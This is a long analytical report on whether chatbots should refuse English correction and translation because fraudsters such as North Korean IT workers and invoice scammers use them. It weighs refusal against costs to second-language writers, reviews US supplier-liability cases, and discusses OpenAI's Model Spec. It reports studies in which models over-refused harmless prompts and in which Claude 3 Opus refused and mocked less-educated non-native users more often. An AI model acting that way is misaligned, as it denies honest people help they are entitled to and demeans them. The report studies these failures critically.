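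Since most of the recorded use was programming, coding help may have done more than English help to keep the workers employed. A shift in the jobs they apply for could help show which matters more. The security company Huntress has found them applying for work in sales, marketing and healthcare, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*. If they can keep marketing jobs for months, coding help is unlikely to be the reason.

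### The scheme before chatbots

The fraud worked before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT was available for less than a third of the time Chapman helped her workers, and the United States was already warning employers about the scheme in 2022. The Slack workspace that McKenzie's group shares with its American partner dates from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that the operation is older than language models. It argues that North Korea could once send out only as many workers as it had spent years training, and that AI removed this limit. On this view, the earlier workers could already program and write adequate English, and AI has mainly increased the number of people who can do the job.

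The joint alert of July 2026 still says that the workers often have high-level technical skills, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of people who can't write basic code. The two descriptions may fit different workers. A skilled programmer who asks Claude to check an occasional email would attract much less attention than someone who asks how to use Outlook.

Even if chatbots make the workers much more fluent in English, they may add little to what the workers could do with translation software. Nobody has published figures on how many jobs the workers could keep using that software alone. A chatbot probably still gives them some advantage, because translation software can translate a remark about a picnic but can't suggest a suitable reply.

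Hiring a person is also much more practical for these workers than for a petty fraudster, because their salaries can cover it. The FBI says they increasingly hire freelancers, usually in or near Pakistan, India and Nigeria, who apply for jobs, attend interviews or do the actual work for a fraction of the pay. Human help can cost very little compared with what it brings in. Chapman charged the workers $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), or about 1% of the scheme's revenue. If every chatbot refused to correct their English, some workers would probably pay a freelancer instead and earn somewhat less.

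### An honest applicant with the same letter

A web developer in Lahore applies for a remote job at an American company under her own name. Her cover letter includes this sentence:

> I have five years experience with React and I am used to work with clients in other time zones.

She asks a chatbot to correct it. After she gets the job, she asks for help with a message to her manager:

> Sorry for late answer. The test is fail because of date format, I will repair it until tomorrow.

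A North Korean worker could send the model exactly the same sentences. He differs from her in other ways:

| | Developer in Lahore | North Korean worker | Who might see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Her own | Stolen, borrowed or forged | Employer, job platform |
| Location | Where she says she is | Hidden, often behind a laptop in someone else's home | Employer, AI company |
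| Payment | An account in her name | Often another person's account, or cryptocurrency | Employer, payment firm |
| Identities | One | Several, sometimes on one AI account | AI company, job platform |

None of this appears in the two messages. A model might detect the several identities if the worker asked for cover letters under different names in one conversation, but he can open a new conversation for each. A careers adviser who helps many clients would also request letters under many names.

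Honest and dishonest applicants may also ask for help in the same way. In one of Anthropic's simulated requests, the user wants simple English without words typical of AI. That looks like an attempt to deceive an employer, but the developer in Lahore may ask for the same thing because she doesn't want her letter to sound machine-written.

The joint alert advises employers to look for profiles with translation errors that don't fit the applicant's supposed country, and warns that language models can produce convincing profiles. Polishing therefore removes a warning sign. But that sign only helped identify workers who claimed to be native speakers, and an employer that rejected everyone with clumsy English would also reject the developer.

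A model has better evidence of deception when a user asks it to invent facts. In another of Anthropic's simulated examples, someone asks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science, and his background later includes a master's degree from Manchester. McKenzie's group generated employment histories with a standard prompt that ruled out American companies, apparently to make them harder for American employers to check. A model could refuse to invent a work history for a real application without affecting the developer, who supplies her own. But the worker could still write the lies himself and ask only for better grammar.

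### Who can notice the fraud

A model that sees one message at a time would find it hard to notice such a scheme. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty with a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look for goods, apparently for Russian defence customers. Each request for a quote or search for suppliers looked ordinary on its own. The manager's purpose was much clearer in other requests, which asked for briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls.

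An AI company can compare accounts and use outside information. Anthropic found the North Korean workers through public reports and tips from other organisations, then banned them. In a separate North Korean campaign, which used fake job offers to spread malware, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four new accounts before they sent any prompts, and the operators abandoned the other two. The checks didn't depend on the operators' English, because the accounts had used internet addresses already linked to North Korea.

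OpenAI says its investigators saw more of the workers' operation because the workers used AI at every stage. But workers can divide their requests between companies, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that people who misuse AI may use different models for different steps.

Employers can see more of the relevant evidence than an AI model can, because they can examine documents, insist on video calls and check where a laptop is. But they may not do this themselves, since the workers Chapman helped often got their jobs through staffing companies. Helpers can also defeat some of the checks. The FBI says workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, take drug tests and give fingerprints in their place.

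Payment firms and job platforms can spot links between jobs that individual employers can't see. A payment firm might see salaries for five supposed employees arrive in one account and then go to the same foreign destination. A platform might find one passport behind several profiles. The workers respond by changing bank accounts and addresses unusually often, which is also a warning sign.

The FBI recommends combining such signs, because no single one is reliable and many also fit legitimate remote workers. It warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to harm real employees and exclude qualified applicants. The developer in Lahore might use a VPN for privacy, or ask for payment through a relative's account because her own bank handles foreign transfers badly.

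The employer can probably do the most to prevent the hiring, since it makes the decision and can ask the applicant for proof of identity. A live identity check might take the developer half an hour, and she would only have to do it once. If a model refused to correct her English, she would have the same problem again with the next message to her manager.

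## Honest writers in a second language: what refusal costs them

Correcting a cover letter, as the developer in Lahore asks for, is one of the most common kinds of chatbot request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, including economists at OpenAI and Harvard, sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and classed 28.1% as writing. Editing or critiquing the user's own text made up 10.6% of all messages and translation another 4.5%, according to forklightning, the newsletter of co-author David Deming. Together these are just over half of writing messages. National Review quotes a passage from the study saying that about two thirds of writing requests modify the user's text, a higher share apparently because it also counts summaries.

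By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. Writing accounted for 24% of them, down from 34% a year earlier. If editing and translation kept their share of writing messages, they came to roughly 2.3 billion a week, and a model that wrongly refused one in a thousand would do so 2.3 million times a week. The number from second-language writers is unknown, because many of these requests come from native speakers and some people want a translation only to read something.

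ChatGPT had grown to more than a billion users by August 2026, and writing was still among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage gains in share since 2023.

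### What writing in English costs scientists

The best measurements of the language barrier come from science, where almost everyone has to publish in English. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. The table compares those who had published only one paper in English. The researchers classed average English proficiency as moderate in Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine, and as low in Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal.

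| | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to write a paper | | 51% | 30% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of the English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| At least often told to improve the English in revision | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

Scientists from countries with low English proficiency need less extra writing time than those from moderate-proficiency countries, but the margins of error overlap. Both groups estimated that they would write the same paper faster in their first language than native English speakers write theirs, so they aren't simply slower writers.

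All of these figures are self-reported, and an author may prefer to blame a rejection on the English instead of the science. The extra writing time also disappears later in people's careers. But the survey included only scientists who had published in English, so it missed anyone who gave up.

A rule against helping possible scammers wouldn't affect most of this work, because a paper about frogs doesn't look like fraud. Scientists' letters are more likely to be refused. The fake HR manager invited Lipson to give a paid guest lecture. Real universities send such invitations too, and some of the people who write them need help with their English.

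### Does AI help narrow the gap?

In the largest analysis so far, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million papers posted to three online archives between 2018 and mid-2024. They used statistical signs in the abstracts to identify when each author started writing with AI, then compared these authors' output with that of similar authors who showed no such signs.

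Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after adopting AI, depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. This difference would be expected if AI removed an obstacle that mainly affects second-language writers. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) similarly found that the difference in output between English-speaking and other countries was clearest among scientists who had barely increased their use of AI, and that it narrowed as use rose.

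Neither result proves that AI caused the increase. Kusumegi and colleagues can detect adoption only when a scientist posts a paper, so the adoption date will often fall in a productive period whether or not AI helped. Names are also a crude guide to someone's first language. And more papers doesn't mean better papers. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex language were less likely to get through peer review, whereas among papers written without AI, they were more likely to.

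*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) adds that such help may strengthen the expectation that good science comes in standard English, and that access to the best tools is uneven. The first is a fair criticism of journals, but a scientist facing a deadline can't do much about it.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants, and the largest gains were in grammar, style and clarity. The programme had banned AI help, but in 2025 a commercial detector classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones.

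Yet each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the average user, who submitted 2.3 of them. Admissions officers could often recognise AI writing and gave lower marks to essays they suspected of it. Many of these applicants probably had the model do far more than correct their grammar. The penalty also depends on the reader wanting the applicant's own writing, whereas a customer with an overdue invoice has no reason to care who corrected the payment reminder.

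### Cleaners, tenants and officials

Researchers have measured less outside universities, but the uses there are closer to what a fraud rule would catch. *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025) describes interviews with immigrant domestic workers, most of whom preferred to text clients so they could use a translation app. One explained that by text, "I can use the translator and explain how much I will charge them", and another said that messages let her use the translator calmly. Some clients also seemed to translate their instructions into Spanish.

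These workers used ordinary apps, which suggests that a chatbot's refusal to help with a short message about a price might do them little harm. Writing about a dispute is harder. A tenant who wants a deposit back has to answer the landlord's objections, stay polite and sound as if she knows her rights. Her letter would name a sum, set a deadline and give an account number, as a forged payment reminder does.

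*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found conversations in 65 languages, with 60.7% of the conversations in English. It argues that help with translation and formal emails can give people access to jobs, consumer rights, healthcare and government services. It also warns that people may struggle to check a text in a language they don't know well. Some of the help therefore does harm. For example, a cleaner who can't read the English version won't notice if the model has changed her price.

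*Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025) studied AI language help in conversations about housing, with 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States as participants. On average, they rated their English at 4.6 out of 7 and their knowledge of how to choose housing there at 2.2. Grammar is the smaller problem for people like them, so a chatbot that also explains what a deposit is would be more useful than a proofreader.

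Poor English can count heavily against someone in an official decision. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, weighed the characteristics of would-be immigrants in simulated decisions. Among human judges, "broken English" counted against an applicant about a third as much as a graduate degree counted in their favour. The penalty was about three quarters the size of the degree's benefit for GPT-4, and slightly larger than the benefit for GPT-3.5. Human judges penalised applicants who used an interpreter even more than those who spoke broken English. Both models are now obsolete, and they judged a description of someone's English instead of a letter. But if offices let newer models with the same tendency sort applications, a clumsy letter could hurt an applicant more than it does now.

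### How models treat second-language writers

A model told to look out for scammers has a reason to judge people by how they write, and at least one model has treated second-language speakers badly without any such instruction. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They asked each question both on its own and after a short biography of the supposed user, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country.

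| Refused to answer | No biography | Less educated, non-native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. It told one that a question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. All three models also gave non-native speakers less accurate answers to the questions about misconceptions.

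The biographies were exaggerated. Many were written by a model, and real users rarely introduce themselves by stating their level of education. The models tested were also from early 2024, so the results don't establish that current Claude or GPT models behave this way, but they give companies a reason to test for it before asking a model to decide who might be a criminal.

Newer tests vary the language of the request instead of the user's background, and they don't show a consistent bias against languages other than English. *TukaBench* (2026) measured over-refusal by sending models harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models often refused close to half of them, perhaps because they reacted to alarming words instead of the sentence's meaning. That rate can't be applied to everyday requests, but refusals were about as common in English as in the African languages. The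 clearer difference was that prompts in the African languages got irrelevant or incoherent answers more often, so speakers of these languages may get poor help even when the model doesn't refuse.

*PowerBench* (2026) compared how often 22 models refused requests, in eight languages, that would shift power from some people to others. On average, the models refused Chinese requests about as often as requests in the eight languages overall. *PowerBench* also cites a 2026 experiment in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili.

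Refusals can still differ between languages on a particular task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which has the test most similar to fluency help, asked models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer hateful. The request was harmless, but the models sometimes refused because of the text they were supposed to fix. They did so much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, and the length of the text didn't explain the difference. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. A woman who asks for a translation of a suspicious message she has received is also making a harmless request that contains someone else's alarming words.

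None of these three tests uses harmless requests that resemble fraud, and none compares good English with faulty English. A company could easily do both by giving its model a few hundred genuine payment reminders and tenants' letters, each in a native speaker's English and in typical second-language English, and counting the refusals for each version.

### From false alarms to flagged corrections

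Programs that judge people by their writing style can misjudge those writing in a second language, as AI-writing detectors have done. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

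This was probably because the detectors checked for predictable wording, which both language models and people with a limited vocabulary tend to produce.

How far this is still true depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. One detector flagged none and another flagged all. The second result isn't evidence of bias against second-language writers in particular, because a detector that flags everything would flag native speakers too. Comparing each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor was more informative. The corrections raised one detector's false alarm rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

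The leading commercial detectors now do much better on unaided writing. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). Published abstracts are more polished than a student's essay, so the results from Isley and colleagues are more relevant. They found that GPTZero's false alarm rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, still concludes that false alarms are worst for students who learned English later. That is probably true of many detectors in use, but no longer seems true of the best ones.

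Second-language writers have a new problem, because the better AI detectors often flag text that a model has polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 abstracts from 2013–2015, and neither flagged any. After a model rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures after rewriting were 80% and 49%. The model's instructions went beyond correcting grammar, so proofreading alone might lead to fewer flags.

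Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss a similar result for letters to a medical journal. Detectors classed at least 97% of the originals as human-written, but flagged 75–85% of the versions ChatGPT polished. In 2023, by contrast, detectors were less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT improved their vocabulary.

People who write in a second language can therefore be penalized whether or not they correct their mistakes. Witchel and colleagues found that readers trust a text with mistakes less, and a university may treat the corrected version as cheating. If chatbots also began to treat faulty English as a possible sign of fraud, these writers would have trouble getting their mistakes fixed.

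### Who can use another tool

People who favour refusal can reply that honest users lose very little. If one chatbot won't correct the tenant's letter, she can paste it into another, or write it in her first language and use translation software. This is often true for short messages in major languages, but a fraudster can get around a refusal just as easily in the same ways.

The fraudster can also spread the time it takes to find another tool over many letters. If the search takes 20 minutes, a man who sends 500 forged reminders spends 2.4 seconds on it per letter, while a tenant with one letter spends the whole 20 minutes. He will remember the tool for next time. The tenant may not know why the chatbot refused, or may think she has done something wrong and send the letter with its mistakes.

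If every large AI company refused these requests, honest users would have fewer alternatives, and some of those left would suit criminals better. Gangs can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers or buy one on the dark web. A bookkeeper is unlikely to set up a model at home and shouldn't have to go to the dark web for one.

Honest writers in poorer countries with low English proficiency seem to have the fewest alternatives. The best evidence comes from Amano and colleagues, who found that scientists from countries with moderate English proficiency tended to ask someone to check their papers as a favour, while Japanese scientists tended to pay a professional editor. Scientists from Bangladesh and Nepal, where incomes and English proficiency are both lower, did neither for most of their papers. A free chatbot may be the only proofreading help many of them have. The scam compounds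 and the North Korean workers, by contrast, can pay for translation programs or freelancers.

Refusal might work best against fraudsters who write in languages with few speakers, because they have few other good tools. Honest people who need those languages have few alternatives too. If only one model wrote good Icelandic and it refused to help with letters about money, a fraudster abroad might give up on Iceland, but an immigrant in Reykjavik trying to recover a deposit would also have no other good tool.

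## Court cases on ordinary services sold to wrongdoers

A company that corrects English for everyone knows that some of its users are fraudsters. US courts have often had to decide whether such a business shares its customers' guilt, and they usually distinguish between knowledge and intent. For example, a print shop that has been open for years knows that a few of its customers have probably printed forged invoices, and it may even know that one particular man is printing them. Neither fact proves that the shop wants his fraud to succeed. Giving him tips on copying a supplier's letterhead, or taking a share of the money, would be much better evidence of that.

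### Sugar and morphine

In the 1930s, five men near Utica, New York, sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up at illegal distilleries. A jury convicted them of conspiracy, or agreeing with others to commit a crime. One of them, a wholesale grocer, had refused a distiller credit, saying "your business is too risky", so he presumably knew what the sugar was for. An appeal court threw out the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Falcone* (1940).

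That decision covered only the charge of conspiracy. The distillers had conspired with one another, and the court held that a supplier who didn't know about their conspiracy couldn't have joined it. Prosecutors hadn't charged the five men with aiding the distilling itself, so the court didn't rule on whether that would have been a crime.

Three years later, a mail-order drug company called Direct Sales tried to use *Falcone* as a defence. It had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people, who passed it on to addicts and dealers. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the morphine an average doctor needed.

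The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Direct Sales' conviction for conspiring with Tate. The company had offered 50% discounts on narcotics and encouraged Tate to order ahead. Federal officials had warned it in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a supplier. About 27% of the 204 doctors convicted of drug offences were its customers, even though they had more than 1,350 wholesalers to choose from.

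The court also relied on the difference between morphine and sugar. A huge order for sugar may be suspicious, but a huge order for a restricted drug can prove that the seller knows of a crime. Discounts on sugar can attract more honest customers, while discounts on morphine mostly increase illegal sales. Correcting English is much more like selling sugar, since almost anyone may have an honest reason to want more of it.

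The court said in a footnote that even a morphine seller who knows of a buyer's wrongdoing, but doesn't encourage him to buy, may have fairly broad immunity from a conspiracy charge.

### An answering service for prostitutes

The case most similar to a chatbot company's situation involved Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He admitted to the police that some of his customers were prostitutes and said, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He knew that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute because he had been her client, and he knew she was paying for 500 calls a month.

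In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967), the judges accepted that he knew of the crime but found too little evidence that he intended to further it. Direct evidence, such as advice to a customer on using the service illegally, would have been enough. Without it, they said, a court may infer intent from several signs:

- The seller has a stake in the crime. For example, an English landlord had charged a prostitute a grossly inflated rent for a room.
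- The product has no honest use, as with marked cards sold to a casino.
- One buyer orders far more than an honest business would need, or criminals make up a large part of the seller's trade.
- The crime is serious.

Lauria charged his usual prices, nurses and models also used answering services, and prosecutors hadn't shown that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes. Prostitution was only a misdemeanour, the less serious of the two main classes of American crime. The judges held that knowing about a misdemeanour doesn't by itself prove intent to take part in it.

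The judges in Lauria's case were much less lenient about felonies, the more serious class of crime. They said an answering service that knowingly kept taking calls for people passing counterfeit money might be guilty on the basis of knowledge alone, but left open whether this would apply to every felony. Fraud by email is usually a felony under federal law, and passing counterfeit notes is also a way of cheating people, so the decision in Lauria's favour would give little reassurance to a company that knowingly kept helping an invoice fraudster.

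In one of the older cases the judges reviewed, an English attorney drew up papers in 1763 transferring a girl's apprenticeship from a musician to Sir Francis Delaval, who wanted her for prostitution. The court said the attorney must have known that Sir Francis had no means of teaching music. The attorney could recognise the crime more easily than a chatbot correcting a payment reminder could, because the papers made sense only if Sir Francis could teach.

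### Services open to everyone

More recent cases are civil lawsuits, in which victims seek money from companies with millions of customers, but they also depend on whether the company intended to help. After a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, relatives of a victim sued Twitter and other social media companies. They argued that the terrorist group ISIS had used the platforms to recruit members and raise money, and that the companies had done too little to remove the group.

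The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). According to Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2023), the court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" participation in the wrongdoing. The companies hadn't given ISIS special treatment, and their services had only a remote connection to the attack. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects" in a separate opinion quoted by the law firm Akerman, and it doesn't protect every platform in every case.

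Mexico lost a similar case against American gunmakers in 2025 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The gunmakers knew that some dealers sold to drug cartels, but Mexico hadn't identified any particular illegal sale that the gunmakers had helped make. The court required evidence of pervasive and culpable assistance to support such a general accusation.

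An AI company likewise knows that some people use its model for fraud. These decisions suggest that such general knowledge wouldn't make the company an accomplice, but they don't settle whether knowing that a particular account is used for fraud would.

The Supreme Court came closer to that question in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years about connections used to copy music illegally. Sony said Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the copying identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

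The court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose. The music companies could prove this only by showing that Cox had encouraged copying or that its service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the copying and failing to stop it wasn't enough.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the Court's rule went too far. She pointed out that a provider would escape liability even if a new customer said his last provider had cut him off for piracy. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even if he doesn't want anyone shot.

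In Sotomayor's view, Cox didn't know enough. A notice identified a household's connection but not the person using it, who might have been a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. An AI company can often learn much more, because it has the text of each request and can compare an account's requests. Her reasoning would therefore protect an AI company less if it had identified a fraudster and kept serving him.

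The law firm Knobbe Martens says the decision could affect generative AI services. But the majority was interpreting copyright law, so its rule doesn't automatically apply to fraud. A chatbot is also less like internet access than like an answering service, since it does some of the work on each message.

A rule that makes a company liable once it has identified a fraudster may also discourage it from investigating. But a company that is never liable, however much it knows, has less reason to act on what it finds. Sotomayor raised this second problem in objecting to the *Cox* ruling. Congress had offered internet providers protection from lawsuits if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and she argued that after the ruling they no longer needed that protection.

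### When the service was translation

Translation was part of the alleged crime in the prosecution of Tarek Mehanna, an American from a Boston suburb. In 2004, at 21, he travelled to Yemen and looked for a terrorist training camp but failed to find one. From 2005 he translated Arabic material, some of it produced by al-Qaeda, into English for a website whose members sympathised with the group.

Prosecutors charged him with several crimes, including three counts related to giving terrorists "material support", which can include a service such as translation. They argued that either the trip or the translations could justify a conviction on those counts. The jury found him guilty without saying which it had relied on, and the judge sentenced him to 17 and a half years in prison.

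Tarek Mehanna argued on appeal that the jury might have convicted him for translations protected by the constitutional right to free speech. The First Circuit upheld his convictions in *United States of America v. Tarek Mehanna* (2013). It approved the trial judge's instructions, under which translating for al-Qaeda could be a crime only if Mehanna had acted in coordination with the group or at its direction. Independently promoting the group's goals was not a crime under the laws at issue. The court also rejected Mehanna's proposed requirement that he must have worked directly with the group.

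The judges then found that the evidence about Yemen was strong enough to support the convictions on its own. Under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, the convictions would therefore stand even if the evidence about the translations was too weak. As a result, the judges never decided whether Mehanna had coordinated his translations with al-Qaeda closely enough to commit a crime.

The two sides disagreed about what the evidence showed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, al-Qaeda had asked the website for translations, and Mehanna knew this. An administrator had sent him an unreleased al-Qaeda video, which he translated. According to SCOTUSblog's *Mehanna v. United States*, Mehanna's side said he chose his own material and had no contact with al-Qaeda. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2014.

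Just Security, a legal website, concluded that the case wouldn't become the important free-speech precedent many had expected. In *The First Circuit and the First Amendment* (2013), the law professor Peter Margulies thought the case offered more guidance than others had suggested. The approved instructions give some guidance, but the case isn't a precedent for convicting someone on translations alone.

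Mehanna's case is an imperfect guide to fraud. He could claim that he was expressing political and religious views, but a man who forges an invoice has no free-speech right to deceive its recipient. Congress also wrote a special law for terrorist groups, under which someone who knowingly supports a designated group can be guilty if he knows of its connection to terrorism, even if he doesn't intend to further its attacks.

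If a similar law covered fraud, "coordination" would do little to distinguish the bookkeeper's request from the scammer's, because a chatbot corrects each reminder at its user's request. The company's guilt would depend mainly on what it knew about the user.

### The payment reminder

The corrected payment reminder has a legitimate use, since businesses send such letters every day, and a general-purpose chatbot has many other honest uses. But a criminal who sells a dark-web model and advertises it for fraud is encouraging the crime, and couldn't cite the honest uses of language models in general as a defense.

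Volume is harder to judge because corrections, unlike a doctor's morphine purchases, have no normal yearly amount. An invoice fraudster may need only one, which he can then send to 500 companies. Fraudsters also seem unlikely to make up much of a large AI company's business. Even if they sent ten million of the roughly 2.3 billion editing and translation requests that ChatGPT may have received each week in mid-2025, that would be about 0.4%. The pattern of an account's requests, such as many suppliers sharing one bank account, would be much better evidence than their number.

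An AI company that charges everyone the same subscription has little stake in the fraud. It earns the same few dollars from a scammer as from a bookkeeper, and earns no more if a victim pays. This would change if it charged known scam compounds extra or took a percentage of their income. A developer who sold a translation program mainly to scam compounds would be in a much weaker legal position than the company whose general model the program used.

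The remaining question is whether the company has specific knowledge of one user. No employee knows anything about the man who pastes in three sentences and asks for correct English. He might state that he intends to deceive someone, which OpenAI's written rule on editing and translation covers, but it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its model has processed. Lauria and the grocer knew about their customers themselves, and none of these cases involved a business whose software had processed such a statement without any employee seeing it.

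Once OpenAI's staff had investigated the accounts in Poipet and established that they belonged to a scam network, they knew which users were committing fraud. If OpenAI had kept serving those accounts, its position would have been much closer to the California judges' counterfeit-money example than to Lauria's case.

### Limits of the comparison

Criminal law sets a minimum standard of conduct. A translator who strongly suspects that a client's invoice is forged may be safe from prosecution, because suspicion isn't proof of intent. She should still refuse the job. Likewise, an AI company can have good reasons to refuse a request even if fulfilling it wouldn't make the company an accomplice.

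Courts also have reasons for caution that apply to chatbots. In Lauria's case, the judges worried about the disruption that "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness" would cause if people had to police minor crimes. Fraud is more serious, but a model that questioned everyone who asked for help with an invoice would disrupt honest businesses in a similar way.

A court examines one defendant's conduct after lawyers have spent months gathering evidence, whereas a model has to respond within seconds, under a rule that affects millions of people at once. A grocer who wrongly turns away one customer does little harm, but a small error rate in a chatbot could affect thousands of honest writers a day. The company that makes the chatbot can also look for patterns across accounts, which a grocer can't. The company's size is therefore a reason to expect it to investigate more, but also to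 be careful about refusing.

Other legal systems may use a different test for when a supplier is guilty. In 1959 an English court upheld the conviction of a man who had supplied oxygen-cutting equipment to someone he knew planned to break into a bank. The California judges cited this as a case where a supplier was guilty because of what he knew, even though he had no special stake in the crime.

Legislators can also impose duties on a company without treating it as an accomplice. The judges who cleared Lauria suggested licensing answering services and revoking the licences of those that tolerated prostitution. The newer scam rules in Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore take a similar approach. A duty to investigate reported accounts would give an AI company a legal reason to look for the invoice fraudster, and the bookkeeper could still get her reminder corrected.

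## OpenAI's rule for translating and editing a user's text

The Model Spec is a document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the version of 12 February 2025, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), a model should translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would refuse to write the same text from scratch.

The details below come from the version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, which repeats the February provisions almost word for word. By then OpenAI had put these provisions at "root" level, where neither developers nor users can override them.

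### What the model should and shouldn't do

OpenAI's editing rule covers text that its models may not normally produce, such as instructions for making drugs, private personal data or extreme gore. If a user pastes in such text, the model may still translate it, summarise it or improve its grammar. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should help a user ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it. In another, it should turn an alumni directory that a user uploads into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers.

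The model may work only with what the user supplied. It shouldn't fill gaps in forbidden content, fetch such content from a link, or correct instructions meant for wrongdoing. For example, a model translating a drug recipe mustn't supply a missing temperature.

A payment reminder doesn't need this exception, because a model may write one from scratch anyway. OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour matters more here:

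- The model should refuse to help with wrongdoing, including by improving a plan the user has written.
- It should refuse once the user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would give someone else the same information.
- If the purpose is unclear, it should typically assume the best and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI illustrates this with a geometry question. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should answer that it is about 4.2 cubic metres, without asking whether he plans to build it. The model should refuse if the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives.

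OpenAI's usage policies forbid scams, but OpenAI says such violations are "difficult to address at the level of model behavior" because they depend on what people do with a text afterwards. It deals with them mainly outside the model, for example by monitoring for unusual activity and banning accounts. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported one round of bans that included romance scammers.

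Under these rules, a model should correct the bare reminder for both the bookkeeper and the fraudster, but it should refuse the fraudster if he adds that he wants to impersonate the company's supplier.

The rules are less clear when the text is plainly a scam but the user's purpose is unknown. Suppose someone pastes in a clumsy notice from a "bank" asking customers to reply with their passwords. If she asks for a Japanese translation, she may well have received the notice herself. If she asks for better English, she is more likely to be a scammer, or someone preparing a phishing test for staff, because people who receive a scam rarely need to polish it. OpenAI lists translation and grammar correction together, and neither of its examples involves text meant to deceive a third person. A model would polish the notice if it assumed good intentions, but refuse if it treated the notice as part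 of a user's plan.

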